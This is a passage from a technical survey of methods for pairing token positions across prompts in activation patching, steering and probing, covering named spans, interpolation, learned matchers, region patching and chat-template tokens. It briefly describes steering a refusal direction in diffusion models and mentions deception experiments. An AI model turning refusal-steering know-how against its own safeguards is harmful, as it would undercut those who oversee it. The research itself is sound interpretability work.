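2. Treat each span as one position in a graph that all prompts share. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of the matching edges between their tokens, averaged over the prompts.
3. Select a circuit from the shared graph. To test it on a particular prompt, replace each selected edge with all the token-level edges it stands for.

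The result is a single circuit that applies to prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues tested such circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on the indirect object and greater-than tasks and on sentences that reveal gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. They measured how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's. The position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and on greater-than the difference was orders of magnitude. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one.

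The choice of spans affects how faithful the resulting circuits are. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas with and without information on which tokens most affected the model's output. For the greater-than task, the schema written without this information put all four digits of the start year in one span, while the human schema and the one written with the information separated the first two digits from the last two. The single span gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at larger sizes. With the information, the automatic schemas produced circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas.

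A wide span can also bring back the original problem, because step 2 adds up the scores within each span, where they can cancel. Mo and colleagues found that in Meditron3, a medical language model, the peak patching effect was 0.176 at the last token of a drug name, 0.086 at the token before it and 0.004 at the first token. A span covering the whole name would merge these effects and hide the differences between them.

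The main restriction is that every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" put the country and the relation in opposite orders, so they can't share a graph. An edge from the country to the relation in one sentence would have to run backwards in the other, which attention doesn't allow.

### Interpolating between markers

A schema treats all the tokens in a span alike. To patch a single token, a researcher needs a finer map. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses prompts with fixed section markers such as SITUATION, TASK, CONSTRAINT and ACTION. These serve as anchors, along with the option labels, the reward amounts, the time values and the two ends of the prompt. Each anchor in the source maps to the same anchor in the target, and the positions in between map proportionally. If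 a source segment runs from a to b and its target segment from c to d, position p maps to

p′ = c + (p − a)(d − c)/(b − a).

Suppose a segment runs from 40 to 52 in the source and from 44 to 60 in the target. Position 46, halfway through the source segment, maps to

p′ = 44 + (46 − 40)(60 − 44)/(52 − 40) = 44 + 8 = 52,

which is halfway through the target segment. Position 41 maps to 45.33 and has to be rounded to 45. After rounding, the 13 source positions map to 13 of the 17 target positions, while positions 46, 50, 54 and 58 receive nothing. If the researcher patches the whole segment, those four keep the activations of the target run. In the other direction, 17 positions have to fit into 13, so some targets have two candidate sources. When both segments have the same length, the formula reduces to a constant shift.

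Interpolation assumes extra tokens are spread evenly over the segment. Suppose instead that all four extra tokens belong to a longer date, which occupies positions 44 and 45 in the source and 48 to 53 in the target. The first word after the date is at position 46 in the source and 54 in the target, but the formula maps it to 52, inside the date. Anchors at the amounts and time values reduce this error because those parts vary in length. An anchor just after each of them would reduce it further.

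Interpolation makes a larger error when one prompt lacks a section. In one pair from the study, the prompts have 166 and 142 tokens, and the CONSTRAINT section at positions 83 to 106 of the longer prompt has no counterpart in the shorter one. If the nearest shared anchors were at 70 and 107 in the longer prompt and at 70 and 83 in the shorter one, interpolation would map all 24 constraint tokens to positions 75 to 83, which hold other text. It would be safer to leave such a section unpatched, or to patch it only between prompts that both have one.

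The study doesn't compare interpolation with a simpler map, so it's unknown whether interpolation works better. Many of the study's results don't depend on the map, because the sweep over layers patches the residual stream at the last token before the model's choice, which is easy to find in both prompts. The map matters for the sweep over positions, which moves in steps of 1, 5 or 10 tokens. An error of two tokens hardly affects a claim about a whole section, but it could invalidate a claim about one word.

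### Training a network to find the pairs

When prompts have no markers, a network can learn which positions to pair. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to select where to patch Llama3-8B. This network receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the activations from two prompts, such as the target "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris".

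The network gives every pair of source and target positions a score between 0 and 1. Each target position also gets a score for being left unchanged. During training, the method blends source activations according to these scores. During testing, it keeps a pair only if that pair has the highest score for both its source token and its target token. In the example, it pairs "Paris" with "nna", the last token of "Vienna", and the patched model answers "France". The network also learns which 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation to copy.

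Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a patch changes one fact about an entity and leaves its other facts alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7 on average, compared with 76.0 for the previous best method, which always patches the last token of the entity's name. In one comparison, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation.

Such a flexible matcher can create the effect it is used to measure, because its training rewards any patch that produces the desired answer, whether or not the model normally uses that position for the concept. Sun and colleagues anticipated one shortcut, so they hid from the network which fact the target prompt asks about. With that information, the network could have chosen an effective position only when a change would be rewarded, without finding where any fact is stored.

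Training included a penalty that discourages the network from copying one source token to many target tokens. Without the penalty, the network learned another shortcut: it copied the last token of the entity into most of the target prompt. When the penalty was too strong, it blended all the source activations. Versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and too strong a penalty all scored about 94% with blended activations, but only the moderate version still worked when the method required one-to-one pairs. A high score from blended activations is therefore weak evidence of a correct match.

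The one-to-one pairs need checking too. For cities whose names have three tokens, the standard version nearly always read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-last token of the target name. If the network had found where the model stores the country, we would expect it to read and write at the same position. Sun and colleagues also trained a symmetric version, which treats source and target alike, and it consistently chose the last token in both. Its average score was only 76.9, barely above the older method's. Compared with that method, it raised the score for cities from about 67 to 84 but lowered the score for verbs from about 77 to 63. So for cities, learned matching helps even when it reads and writes at the same position.

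Sun and colleagues warn that supervised methods like theirs can produce false positives. Another check would be to train the matcher on wrong answers, such as "Brazil" for the country of Paris. If it did nearly as well, much of the effect would come from the matcher. To compare prompt formats, a researcher could also train the matcher on one format and apply it unchanged to another, as with a frozen probe.

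### Patching whole regions

It's often enough to know which region of a prompt matters. In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock patched whole regions to study post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock ran the same prompt through two versions of a model, one from before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one from after. SFT is the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. At a chosen layer, he replaced one version's residual stream with the other's at every position in a region. Both versions read identical tokens, so every position had an exact counterpart.

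The measure is d′, the model's sensitivity to the difference between human and AI texts. It is 0 at chance and negative when the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On 238 textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered d′ in Apertus 1.5 8B from 0.43 to −0.04. These are the results of patching at layer 16 of 32:

| Region replaced | Base model with SFT activations | SFT model with base activations |
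|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Question and answer cue | −0.42 | 0.41 |
| Final position only | −0.15 | −0.08 |

At this layer, the two versions differed in the question and the answer cue, which both come after the text. OLMo 2 7B gave a similar result. But the base model with the SFT question patched in scored −0.42, well below the SFT model. A patched model can behave unlike either of the models it combines, so it would be misleading to treat −0.42 as "more than the whole effect of fine-tuning". Judgements near chance may be especially easy to disturb.

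Results from one layer are also incomplete. When Laubrock repeated the test at 12 layers, the text region in Apertus carried 22% to 46% of the difference in layers 2 to 12 and none from layer 14 onwards. By layer 14, the later positions already contain information from the text, so patching them transfers that information too. The result therefore shows where the difference is located at that layer but doesn't identify the computation that produced it.

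Naming regions lets researchers compare prompts whose parts come in different orders. Laubrock also put the question before the text and patched at layer 16 again. The text still carried little of the difference, at most 22%. The region after the text, which now held only the answer cue "Antwort:", carried the whole difference in one of four tests (two models, each patched in both directions) and 42% to 49% in the others. The question carried 18% to 53% in three tests, and in the fourth, patching it moved the base model away from the SFT model. The separate effects didn't add up to the effect of patching everything, which suggests that the regions act jointly.

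The text is the same in both orders, but "the region after the text" contains different tokens in each. A researcher who matched the two regions only by that name would mistake this difference in content for a change in where the model computes its answer.

Results were more consistent on another task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The base versions of both models did this poorly, and fine-tuning largely corrected it. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement when the question came first and 75% when the statement came first. With the statement first, the model hasn't yet read the question at those positions, so fine-tuning must have changed how it represents the statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement with the question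 first and none with the statement first.

Region patching avoids the matching problem here only because both runs use the same prompt. A researcher who wanted to patch the question from a plain completion into a chat prompt would still have to pair the tokens inside the region.

### Comparing importance without copying activations

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, never copy activations from one prompt to another, so they don't need to pair tokens. They studied why models call software tools that can't do what the user wants. In one example, the user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only tool checks the Nintendo Switch store. The model calls the tool anyway, apparently because the game and the country fit the tool's two parameters, title and region.

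Two changes to the tool separate the possible reasons. The first replaces it with a PlayStation tool, which is relevant. The second replaces the region parameter with one for downloadable content, so the tool is still irrelevant but the user's request no longer fits its parameters. Either change can alter the number of tokens, so ordinary patching would need a map between positions in the two prompts.

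Contrastive Attention Attribution, Liu and colleagues' method, instead uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the model lost a single attention weight, the strength with which one token draws on another. It adds up these estimates for each attention head and each pair of spans, such as the query and the tool definition, following Haklay and colleagues. For each such link, it then calculates

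share = average importance of the link / importance of the strongest link,

with negative values set to 0. The contrast is the link's share in the original prompts minus its share in the altered ones. A high contrast suggests that the link responds to what the researchers changed.

Like a recovery score, the contrast can change because of its denominator alone. Suppose a link has an importance of 2 in both groups, while the strongest link has 4 in the original prompts and 8 in the altered ones. The shares are 0.5 and 0.25, so the contrast is 0.25 even though the link's importance hasn't changed. Setting negative values to 0 also hides a link's change from opposing the measured behaviour to having no effect on it.

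Liu and colleagues tested the links by changing their strength, which doesn't require a position map either. In Qwen3-8B, they selected 23 links for checking the tool's relevance and 23 for matching its parameters. The unmodified model called the tool on 53% of 500 prompts where it was irrelevant. Removing the relevance links raised the rate to 100%, and doubling their strength lowered it to 0%. Removing the parameter links lowered the rate from 53% to 10%, and doubling their strength raised it to 95%.

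These results show that the links affect the decision to call a tool, but they don't show that each set does only what its name suggests. A link that encouraged tool calls in general could behave like a parameter link. Adjusting both sets together provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues strengthened the relevance links and weakened the parameter links, then tested the model on tool templates they hadn't used to find the links. Wrong calls fell from 30.4% to 4.3%. On a general test of tool use, accuracy fell from 71% to 67% for single calls and rose from 62% to 66% for parallel calls, so the model hadn't merely stopped using tools.

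Comparing prompts of different shape still requires corresponding spans. Liu and colleagues divide the prompt differently for different models because the chat templates and instructions differ. Some Qwen3 parameter links run from the end of the prompt to the instruction on how to write a tool call, so they would have no counterpart in a format without that instruction.

The methods differ most in what they require the prompts to have in common:

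| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | One prompt contains the other as an unbroken sequence of tokens | Tokens are added or removed inside the shared part |
| Named spans | Every prompt has the same parts in the same order | Parts change order, or a span merges tokens with different roles |
| Markers with interpolation | Both prompts have the same markers, with extra tokens spread evenly between them | A section is missing, or one phrase accounts for all the extra tokens |
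| Learned matching | A pair that produces the desired answer reflects how the model works | The matcher supplies the effect itself |
| Region patching | Positions match within each region, and its name means the same in every format | The region's contents change with the format, or the patched model behaves unlike either parent |
| Contrastive Attention Attribution | Spans correspond, and normalised importance is comparable between groups | The strongest link changes, or a span has no counterpart |

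## Chat-template tokens as common places to read, patch and steer

Two prompts for a chat model share the tokens of its chat template, even if they have nothing else in common. A researcher can pair the marker that closes the user's message in one prompt with the same marker in another, without interpolating or training a matcher. The information available at a marker depends on whether it comes before or after the text that varies.

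### What a fixed token can hold

If two prompts have the same token at the matched position, the token's own vector cancels when the researcher subtracts one residual stream from the other:

difference after layer L = sum over layers 1 to L of the differences in what attention and the MLPs added.

When the same token appears in two prompts, any difference between its activations comes from its context or its position. In GPT-2, the position vectors contribute to this difference if the token has a different index in each prompt. When the prompts have different words, such as "France" in one and "Italy" in the other, the difference between the activations at those words also comes from the words themselves.

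If only the user's message varies, the markers before it have identical activations in every run. Patching them therefore changes nothing, the difference in means there is zero, and a probe can't tell the runs apart. Patching at these markers is still a useful test of the software, because any effect larger than rounding error means that something is misaligned. Adding a steering vector to an opening marker, however, can change the output, because every later token can attend to that marker.

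The markers after the message can draw on all of it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, described in Anthropic's summary, they changed only a number in the prompt, such as how much Tylenol the user claims to have taken, and measured the emotion vectors immediately before the model's reply. Because the rest of the wording is constant, any change at that point must come from the number.

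The argument establishes only that a fixed token can carry information, and some of these tokens hold little. What a token can carry also depends on which part of the prompt varies. In Natarajan and colleagues' deception experiments, the system prompts differed, so the marker that opens the user's message could carry information about the system prompt but not about the message that follows it.

Opening markers also have constant activations only within one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version by splitting their activations into features. Of the features found only in the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else recovered much of the chat behaviour. The two models have different weights, so even the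 markers before the message may contribute to this result.

### Counting from the two ends

Opening markers always have the same index if the researcher counts from the start of the template. Closing markers move with the length of the message, so the researcher has to count them backwards from the end. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use both counts for the LLaDA models:

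| Position | Token |
|---|---|
| 0 | start-of-text marker |
| 1 to 3 | a marker that opens a header, the label "user", a marker that closes the header |
| 4 and 5 | line breaks |
| no fixed index | the user's message |
| −7 | a marker that closes the message |
| −6 to −3 | a marker that opens a header, two tokens that spell "assistant", a marker that closes the header |
| −2 and −1 | line breaks |

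If the message has n tokens, position −7 is at index n + 6. That index is 14 for an 8-token message and 36 for a 30-token message, but the token there is the same marker in both. When software pads short prompts on the left to run several at once, position 0 is the first token after the padding.

LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Unlike in an ordinary language model, each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, so the markers at positions 0 to 5 can carry information about a message that comes after them.

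Shnaidman and colleagues tested this with harmless requests and requests that a model should decline. At each layer and marker, they computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets, then compared how strongly the resulting directions affected refusals. The best marker came after the message in all three models, but directions from the best markers before the message had similar effects on new requests. In a model with one-way attention, the same calculation at positions 0 to 5, which come before the message, would give a vector of zeros.

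The steering intervention covered every position and layer, so the experiment shows where researchers can read the information, but not that steering has to act there. Models with the same kinds of template markers also don't necessarily share a direction, since the best direction from LLaDA had no measurable effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model with similar markers.

### Moving a request to another prompt

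Variengien and Winsor (2025) provide broad evidence in *Look Before You Leap* that the last position can serve as a common place for patching. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks in which a model must retrieve an item. Each prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as "What is the city of the story?" The tasks cover question answering, translation, factual recall, quantities in word problems, repeated letter patterns and Python code.

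Every context describes a table of items and attributes, and every request is a query on that table. Any request in a task makes sense for any context in the same task, so a researcher can combine the request from one prompt with the context from another and still know the right answer.

Suppose the source prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while the target tells one about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor copied only the residual stream at the last position. In Pythia-2.8B, patches at different depths gave three kinds of answer, which would look like this in the example:

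| Layer of the patch | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | The patch changes nothing |
| 15 or 16 | Paris | The source's request applied to the target's story |
| After 27 | London | The patch delivers the source's finished answer |

To answer "Paris", which is wrong for both prompts, the model has to combine the source prompt's question with the target prompt's story. At layers 15 and 16, it did this as accurately as it answers ordinary questions.

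Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the 106 combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70%. In 98 of them, the patched model gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a right answer. The figure exceeded 90% in 56 of them, according to Variengien's summary of the work. These results come from the best layer for each combination, so they are somewhat optimistic. The main exception was the letter-pattern task in large models, perhaps because the request is so simple that they process it and find the answer in the same layers.

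To check whether the patch had worked by pushing the model into an unnatural state, Variengien and Winsor wrote prompts that actually combined the target's story with the source's question. On these prompts, the later components of Pythia-2.8B behaved much as they did after the patch, with differences below 12%.

Most of these prompts are plain text, so the fixed tokens come from the designers' wording and not from a chat template. In one version of the story task, the prompt's ending depends on the question, for example "The story takes place in", so the last token reveals part of the request. Another version avoids this by always ending with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. The results for Pythia-2.8B come from the second version.

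A mixed version includes prompts with the question before or after the story. Patching worked there too, and Variengien and Winsor conclude that the activation reflects the question's meaning, not surface features of the text. The mixture has three layouts, so about a third of randomly chosen pairs have the same layout. A test using only pairs with different layouts would be more demanding.

An example in Variengien's summary uses an even smaller fixed token, a colon. The source prompt is "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" and the target is "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", each after some examples of the pattern. The model would normally continue the target with "E". Copying the final colon's activation from the source into the target makes the model answer "3", the value of B in the target. Although both prompts end in the same token, the source colon's activation carries the instruction to look up B.

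According to the summary, the model may also work out the request over several earlier tokens and copy the result to the last position, so researchers should not assume that the work happens there. The model may also use different components at the same position for different prompts. In Pythia-2.8B, some attention heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. Patching whole layers at the last position can therefore give the same result for two prompts even if their circuits differ.

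The method requires only one pair of matching positions, so it also works when one prompt contains extra text. Variengien and Winsor inserted distracting text that led Pythia-12B to name the wrong city, lowering its accuracy to 15.5%. Copying the last position from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. In Pythia-410M, with a different distractor, accuracy rose from 0% to 70.5%. All the prompts asked for the city, so this test doesn't show that the method would work for an unfamiliar question.

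### Choosing a tool at a quotation mark

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which of several tools a model calls. They put a list of tools and a user's request inside the model's chat template, then began the reply with the JSON text that precedes a tool's name. The last prompt token was therefore an opening quotation mark in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and the next token had to begin the tool's name.

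For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the quotation mark over a few example requests. They used the difference between two tools' averages as a steering vector and added it at the same token after the last layer. Eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters then wrote the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of 210 ordered pairs of tools, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. Most targets didn't suit the request, so this measures control over the name, not whether the call was useful.

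Another version of the abstract reports 77% to 100% across 12 models, with 93% to 100% for models of at least 4 billion parameters. The two versions differ mainly in scoring. The original test accepted a partial match with the tool's name, which overstates success because four of the 15 names begin with "get", such as get_weather and get_news.

Steering once after the last layer changes only the first token of the answer, so it can't select among the four tools whose names start with "get". If the request already leads to one of them, steering can't produce another, which rules out 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. If the request is for one of the other 11 tools, steering can reach at most one of the four, because the model always completes "get" the same way. That rules out another 11 × 3 = 33 pairs. The maximum is 210 − 12 − 33 = 165 pairs, or 79%, and the three strongest models reached 161 to 163. The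 position before a name is therefore a poor place to study a choice that appears only in the name's second token.

Success after the last layer also doesn't show that the vector represents the choice of tool. Forcing the model to write the target's first token switched even more pairs, so the vector may only raise that token's score. To test this, Wu, Wang and colleagues removed the part of the vector that directly raises the scores of tool names, then restored the vector's length. After the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched. At the best middle layers, the vector kept 92% to 100% of its switches, so its effect depends on the layer even when the token is fixed. These results come from one model in each family, tested on a list in which every tool name had a different first token.

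Keeping the quotation mark constant seems to help across formats. The researchers rewrote the tool list in four ways, including as JSON schemas and as a shuffled, numbered list. After the last layer, vectors from the original list kept 83% to 110% of their effect. The web agent's vector lost about a third of its effect under a new list format, but its answer format also changed. A vector that raises one token's score should transfer easily, so the middle layers are a better test. Steering there switched 51 to 140 pairs across the formats and always beat a vector that only raises the name's score.

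A comparison within Gemma 3 4B gives more direct evidence for using a shared template. Wu, Wang and colleagues used average activations from the base model to identify the tool in the chat model's activations, and vice versa. When both models had the same template, averages from one model were 78% to 93% as accurate on the other as that model's own averages in the middle layers. The averages transferred much less well when each model had its own template.

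The activation at the quotation mark may reflect the topic of the request rather than the model's choice of tool, because a text encoder that sees only the request identifies the right tool about as well. Shuffling the tool list sometimes changes the model's answer while the request stays the same. In those cases, Gemma's activation matched the answer it gave with that list order 172 times and the answer it gave with the other order 75 times. The counts were 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 76 each in Qwen 3 4B. The evidence that the activation reflects the choice itself is clear only in Gemma.

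### Reading a decision before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether a model has already decided to use a tool before it writes any reasoning. The study trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B at the position just before the first reasoning token, to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of those four cases. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the probes' performance dropped, but it recovered towards the end.

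The researchers then took the difference in means at that position and used it to add or remove tool calls. These are the shares of 100 decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on:

| | When2Call: calls removed / added | BFCL: calls removed / added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% / 62% | 26% / 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% / 21% | 58% / 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. In one example, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The steered model called it to set the volume to 100, and its reasoning led to that call.

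The high AUROC is weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems, because a probe could do well by detecting whether a suitable tool is available. Some When2Call prompts contain no tools, and the BFCL test combines one set of prompts whose tools fit the request with another whose tools don't. The steering results do show that the direction affects the decision, but Esakkiraja and colleagues read the vector at one position and applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout its reply. Their experiment doesn't test whether intervening only at the pre-reasoning position would be enough.

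### Fixed positions, signal positions and averages

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, November 2026) sorts the usual rules for choosing a token position into three families. A researcher can use a fixed place such as the end of the prompt, tokens tied to the signal such as the last token of a name, or a combination of many tokens, often an average.

Their experiment compares examples of the first two kinds. Models moved through small mazes, writing out their reasoning before each step. The probe predicted which of four directions the model would choose if it had to answer at that point. To find tokens related to this choice, the researchers estimated which words each activation made the model more likely to write, then added up the probabilities of words related to direction. They compared the token with the highest total in each sentence with a random token and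 with the punctuation mark at the end.

These are the results for linear probes in GPT-OSS-20B. The measure is accuracy averaged over the four directions, so chance is 0.25:

| Probe trained on | Tested on signal tokens | Tested on random tokens | Tested on final punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal tokens | 0.606 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Random tokens | 0.570 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Final punctuation | 0.489 | 0.413 | 0.580 |

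When the same rule chose the tokens for training and testing, the probe trained on punctuation scored within three points of the one trained on signal tokens, and it didn't need a list of direction words. But the punctuation probe did much worse on other tokens, and the signal-token probe did much worse on punctuation. Two prompt formats could therefore give different results just because the researcher read different kinds of token in them.

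The comparison is limited because punctuation in a model's reasoning isn't a chat-template token, and Dimofte and colleagues tested neither template tokens nor averages. They describe the study, which covers one environment and two models, as work in progress. Accuracy still rose with the estimated strength of the signal when they excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, which suggests that the result doesn't come simply from selecting words such as "left".

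Signal tokens are better for finding information than for comparing formats. If a researcher selects the best tokens separately in each format, the type of token may change along with the format. Fixed tokens avoid this but may miss information stored elsewhere.

Averaging removes the need to match individual positions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), for example, averages activations over all the tokens of a reply to build vectors for 53 traits. But averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. If one token has a signal of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.025 for a reply of 40 tokens and 0.0025 for one of 400, so a longer answer format can make the same signal look ten times smaller. A trait that affects every token doesn't have this problem.

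A weighted average can favour the useful tokens, but the weights may depend on the format. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) combines activations from the instruction "Give me the capital city of a country I name:" into a single vector, which replaces one token in a new prompt. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a plain completion, weighting tokens by position alone reached 56.4%. In the chat-formatted Instruct version, the hand-made weighting stayed close to 5.9%. The model changed along with the format, so the format may not account for the whole drop. The paper proposes learning the weights from data instead.

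### Naming a position by its role

"The last token" sounds like a fixed position, but it refers to different tokens in different model families. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, list the endings of three chat templates. If every marker and label is one token, the last five positions look like this:

| Position | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
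| −5 | marker that closes the user's message | user's text | user's text |
| −4 | line break | user's text | user's text |
| −3 | marker that opens a message | marker that opens the assistant's turn | marker that closes the user's message |
| −2 | the label "assistant" | marker that opens the reasoning | marker that opens a message |
| −1 | line break | line break | the label "assistant" |

The marker that closes the user's message is at position −5 in Qwen2.5 and −3 in GPT-OSS, and the DeepSeek-R1 ending has no such marker. In GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, position −5 is part of the question. Even the same token at the same position can have a different role in different models. Position −1 is a line break in both Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but it comes immediately before the reply in Qwen2.5 and immediately before the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1.

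A researcher should therefore report a position as "the marker that closes the user's message" or "the last token before the reasoning", and give the index for each model. An easy way to find the index is to format a placeholder message with the model's own template and see which tokens surround it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the template's final tokens to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem. They tried several of these tokens at several layers and kept the combination that predicted best in cross-validation. This is a sensible way to build a predictor, but it is less suitable for comparing models, because the selected token may close the user's message in one model and open the reply in another.

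Even when tokens have matching roles, what comes after them can differ. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, the AUROC of a linear probe on maths problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64, even though the model solved more of them. At high effort, the model does more work between the end of the prompt and its answer, so the prompt's final tokens may contain less of what determines success. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, which suggests that some of the information was present but a linear probe couldn't read it.

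## Designing a shared token format with control tokens

Chat template tokens differ between model families, and researchers can't choose them, but they can add their own tokens to every prompt. There appears to be no published proposal to standardise these added tokens. The closest efforts standardise other parts of an experiment. *nnterp* (2025) provides one software interface for patching and steering models with different architectures, and the MIB benchmark fixes the prompts on which researchers compare methods. A procedure for shared tokens therefore has to combine steps from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested that combination.

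### Markers, placeholders and control tokens

A marker shows where one part of a prompt ends and another begins. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives models patterns of three words, with a caret after the first and second words and a line break after the third. A marker can also appear in the model's own output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses solved examples containing the phrase "The answer is", and these lead the model to write its own answers in the same form. The researchers can then find the token where the model commits to an answer in both the clean and the corrupted run.

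A placeholder is a token that reserves a position where the researcher overwrites the activation. Ideally, it means little to the model by itself.

A control token selects a behaviour, and the model learns the token's meaning either from the prompt or in training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) used written instructions instead. Each prompt contained a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", then either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", then a question about the capital. The correct answer was Paris after the first instruction and London after the second. The instructions differ in length, so the question starts at a different position in each prompt. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by patching only at the last token. Replacing each instruction with a one-token code defined earlier in the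 prompt, such as X for answering from the text, would keep all positions aligned.

Instructions don't change the model's weights, but the model may follow them in some wordings and not in others. Training can make a control token more reliable, but it also changes the model under study. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three models on their task, reaching 85% to 95% accuracy. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that controls whether the model relies on the text or its memory. The same direction worked in the versions without this fine-tuning, including the base models, so at least in this case the training seems to have used something already present.

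### From choosing the tokens to testing new wordings

An experiment with a shared token format can proceed as follows:

1. Choose tokens that remain single inside the finished prompt. Wessel took words from a list of 72,000 entries, kept those that were one token and didn't merge with the caret, and checked the length of every finished prompt.
2. Fix the order of the parts, name each position to be patched, and work out its index in every prompt.
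3. Check that the model follows every rule in every wording.
4. Write each example under every rule and in every wording.
5. Choose a layer and position using some of the wordings, then patch at the same named position in all of them.
6. Report the recovery score for each wording and the spread between wordings, along with the clean, corrupted and patched values.
7. Repeat the test on wordings that played no part in choosing the layer or position.

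For step 2, a regular layout lets the researcher calculate each index. In Wessel's prompts, a complete pattern takes six tokens and the unfinished one at the end takes four. Let b be 1 if the model adds a start token and 0 if it doesn't. In a prompt with n complete patterns, numbered from 0, the positions are

third word of pattern i = b + 6i + 4,

last token of the prompt = b + 6n + 3.

With a start token, the last token is at position 64 after ten patterns and at position 10 after one. Wessel could therefore copy activations from position 64 of a long prompt to position 10 of a short one without interpolation.

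For step 3, ordinary accuracy is too lenient. A model that always copies from the text gets half of Minder and colleagues' prompts right. They instead calculated

pair accuracy = share of examples answered correctly under both rules,

which would be 0 for that model. In a shared format, the researcher should calculate it separately for each wording. If the model fails the task, patching can't show how it does it. According to Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, GPT-2 small completed 92% of their indirect object sentences correctly but answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. A patching result from GPT-2 small on those questions would say little about how models handle multiple choice.

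Step 4 balances the wordings across the rules, so the part due to format cancels when the researcher subtracts one rule's average activation from the other's. The codes need balancing too, because if X always means "answer from the text", a steering vector may push the model towards whatever it associates with the letter X. Swapping the meanings of the codes in half the prompts prevents this, much as Gao and colleagues did with answer letters.

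### Two rules in five wordings

Suppose a prompt contains the false statement "The capital of Italy is Oslo". The right answer is "Oslo" under a copying rule and "Rome" under a recall rule. Every prompt first defines two codes, X for answering from the text and Y for answering from memory. It then gives one of the codes, the statement and question in one of five wordings, and the cue "Answer:". With 100 such facts, two rules and five wordings, there are 1,000 prompts. Adding a second copy with the meanings of X and Y swapped makes 2,000.

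The code comes before the wording, so its activation is identical in all five wordings. To check the software, use source and target prompts that differ only in the code. Copying the residual stream at the code before the first layer is then the same as replacing the code, so the recovery score must be exactly 1. Copying it at a later layer is more informative, because the score drops once later tokens have received information from the original code.

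The main patch acts on the colon of "Answer:" at a middle layer. The source run uses the copying rule and the target run uses the recall rule. The readout is

LD = logit("Oslo") − logit("Rome").

These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Wording | LD, copying rule | LD, recall rule | LD, patched | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after the text | +5 | −5 | +4.5 | 0.95 |
| Unfinished sentence | +4 | −4 | +3.2 | 0.90 |
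| Row of a table | +6 | −4 | +5.2 | 0.92 |
| Dialogue | +6 | −4 | +4.8 | 0.88 |
| Question before the text | +2 | −3 | −2.5 | 0.10 |

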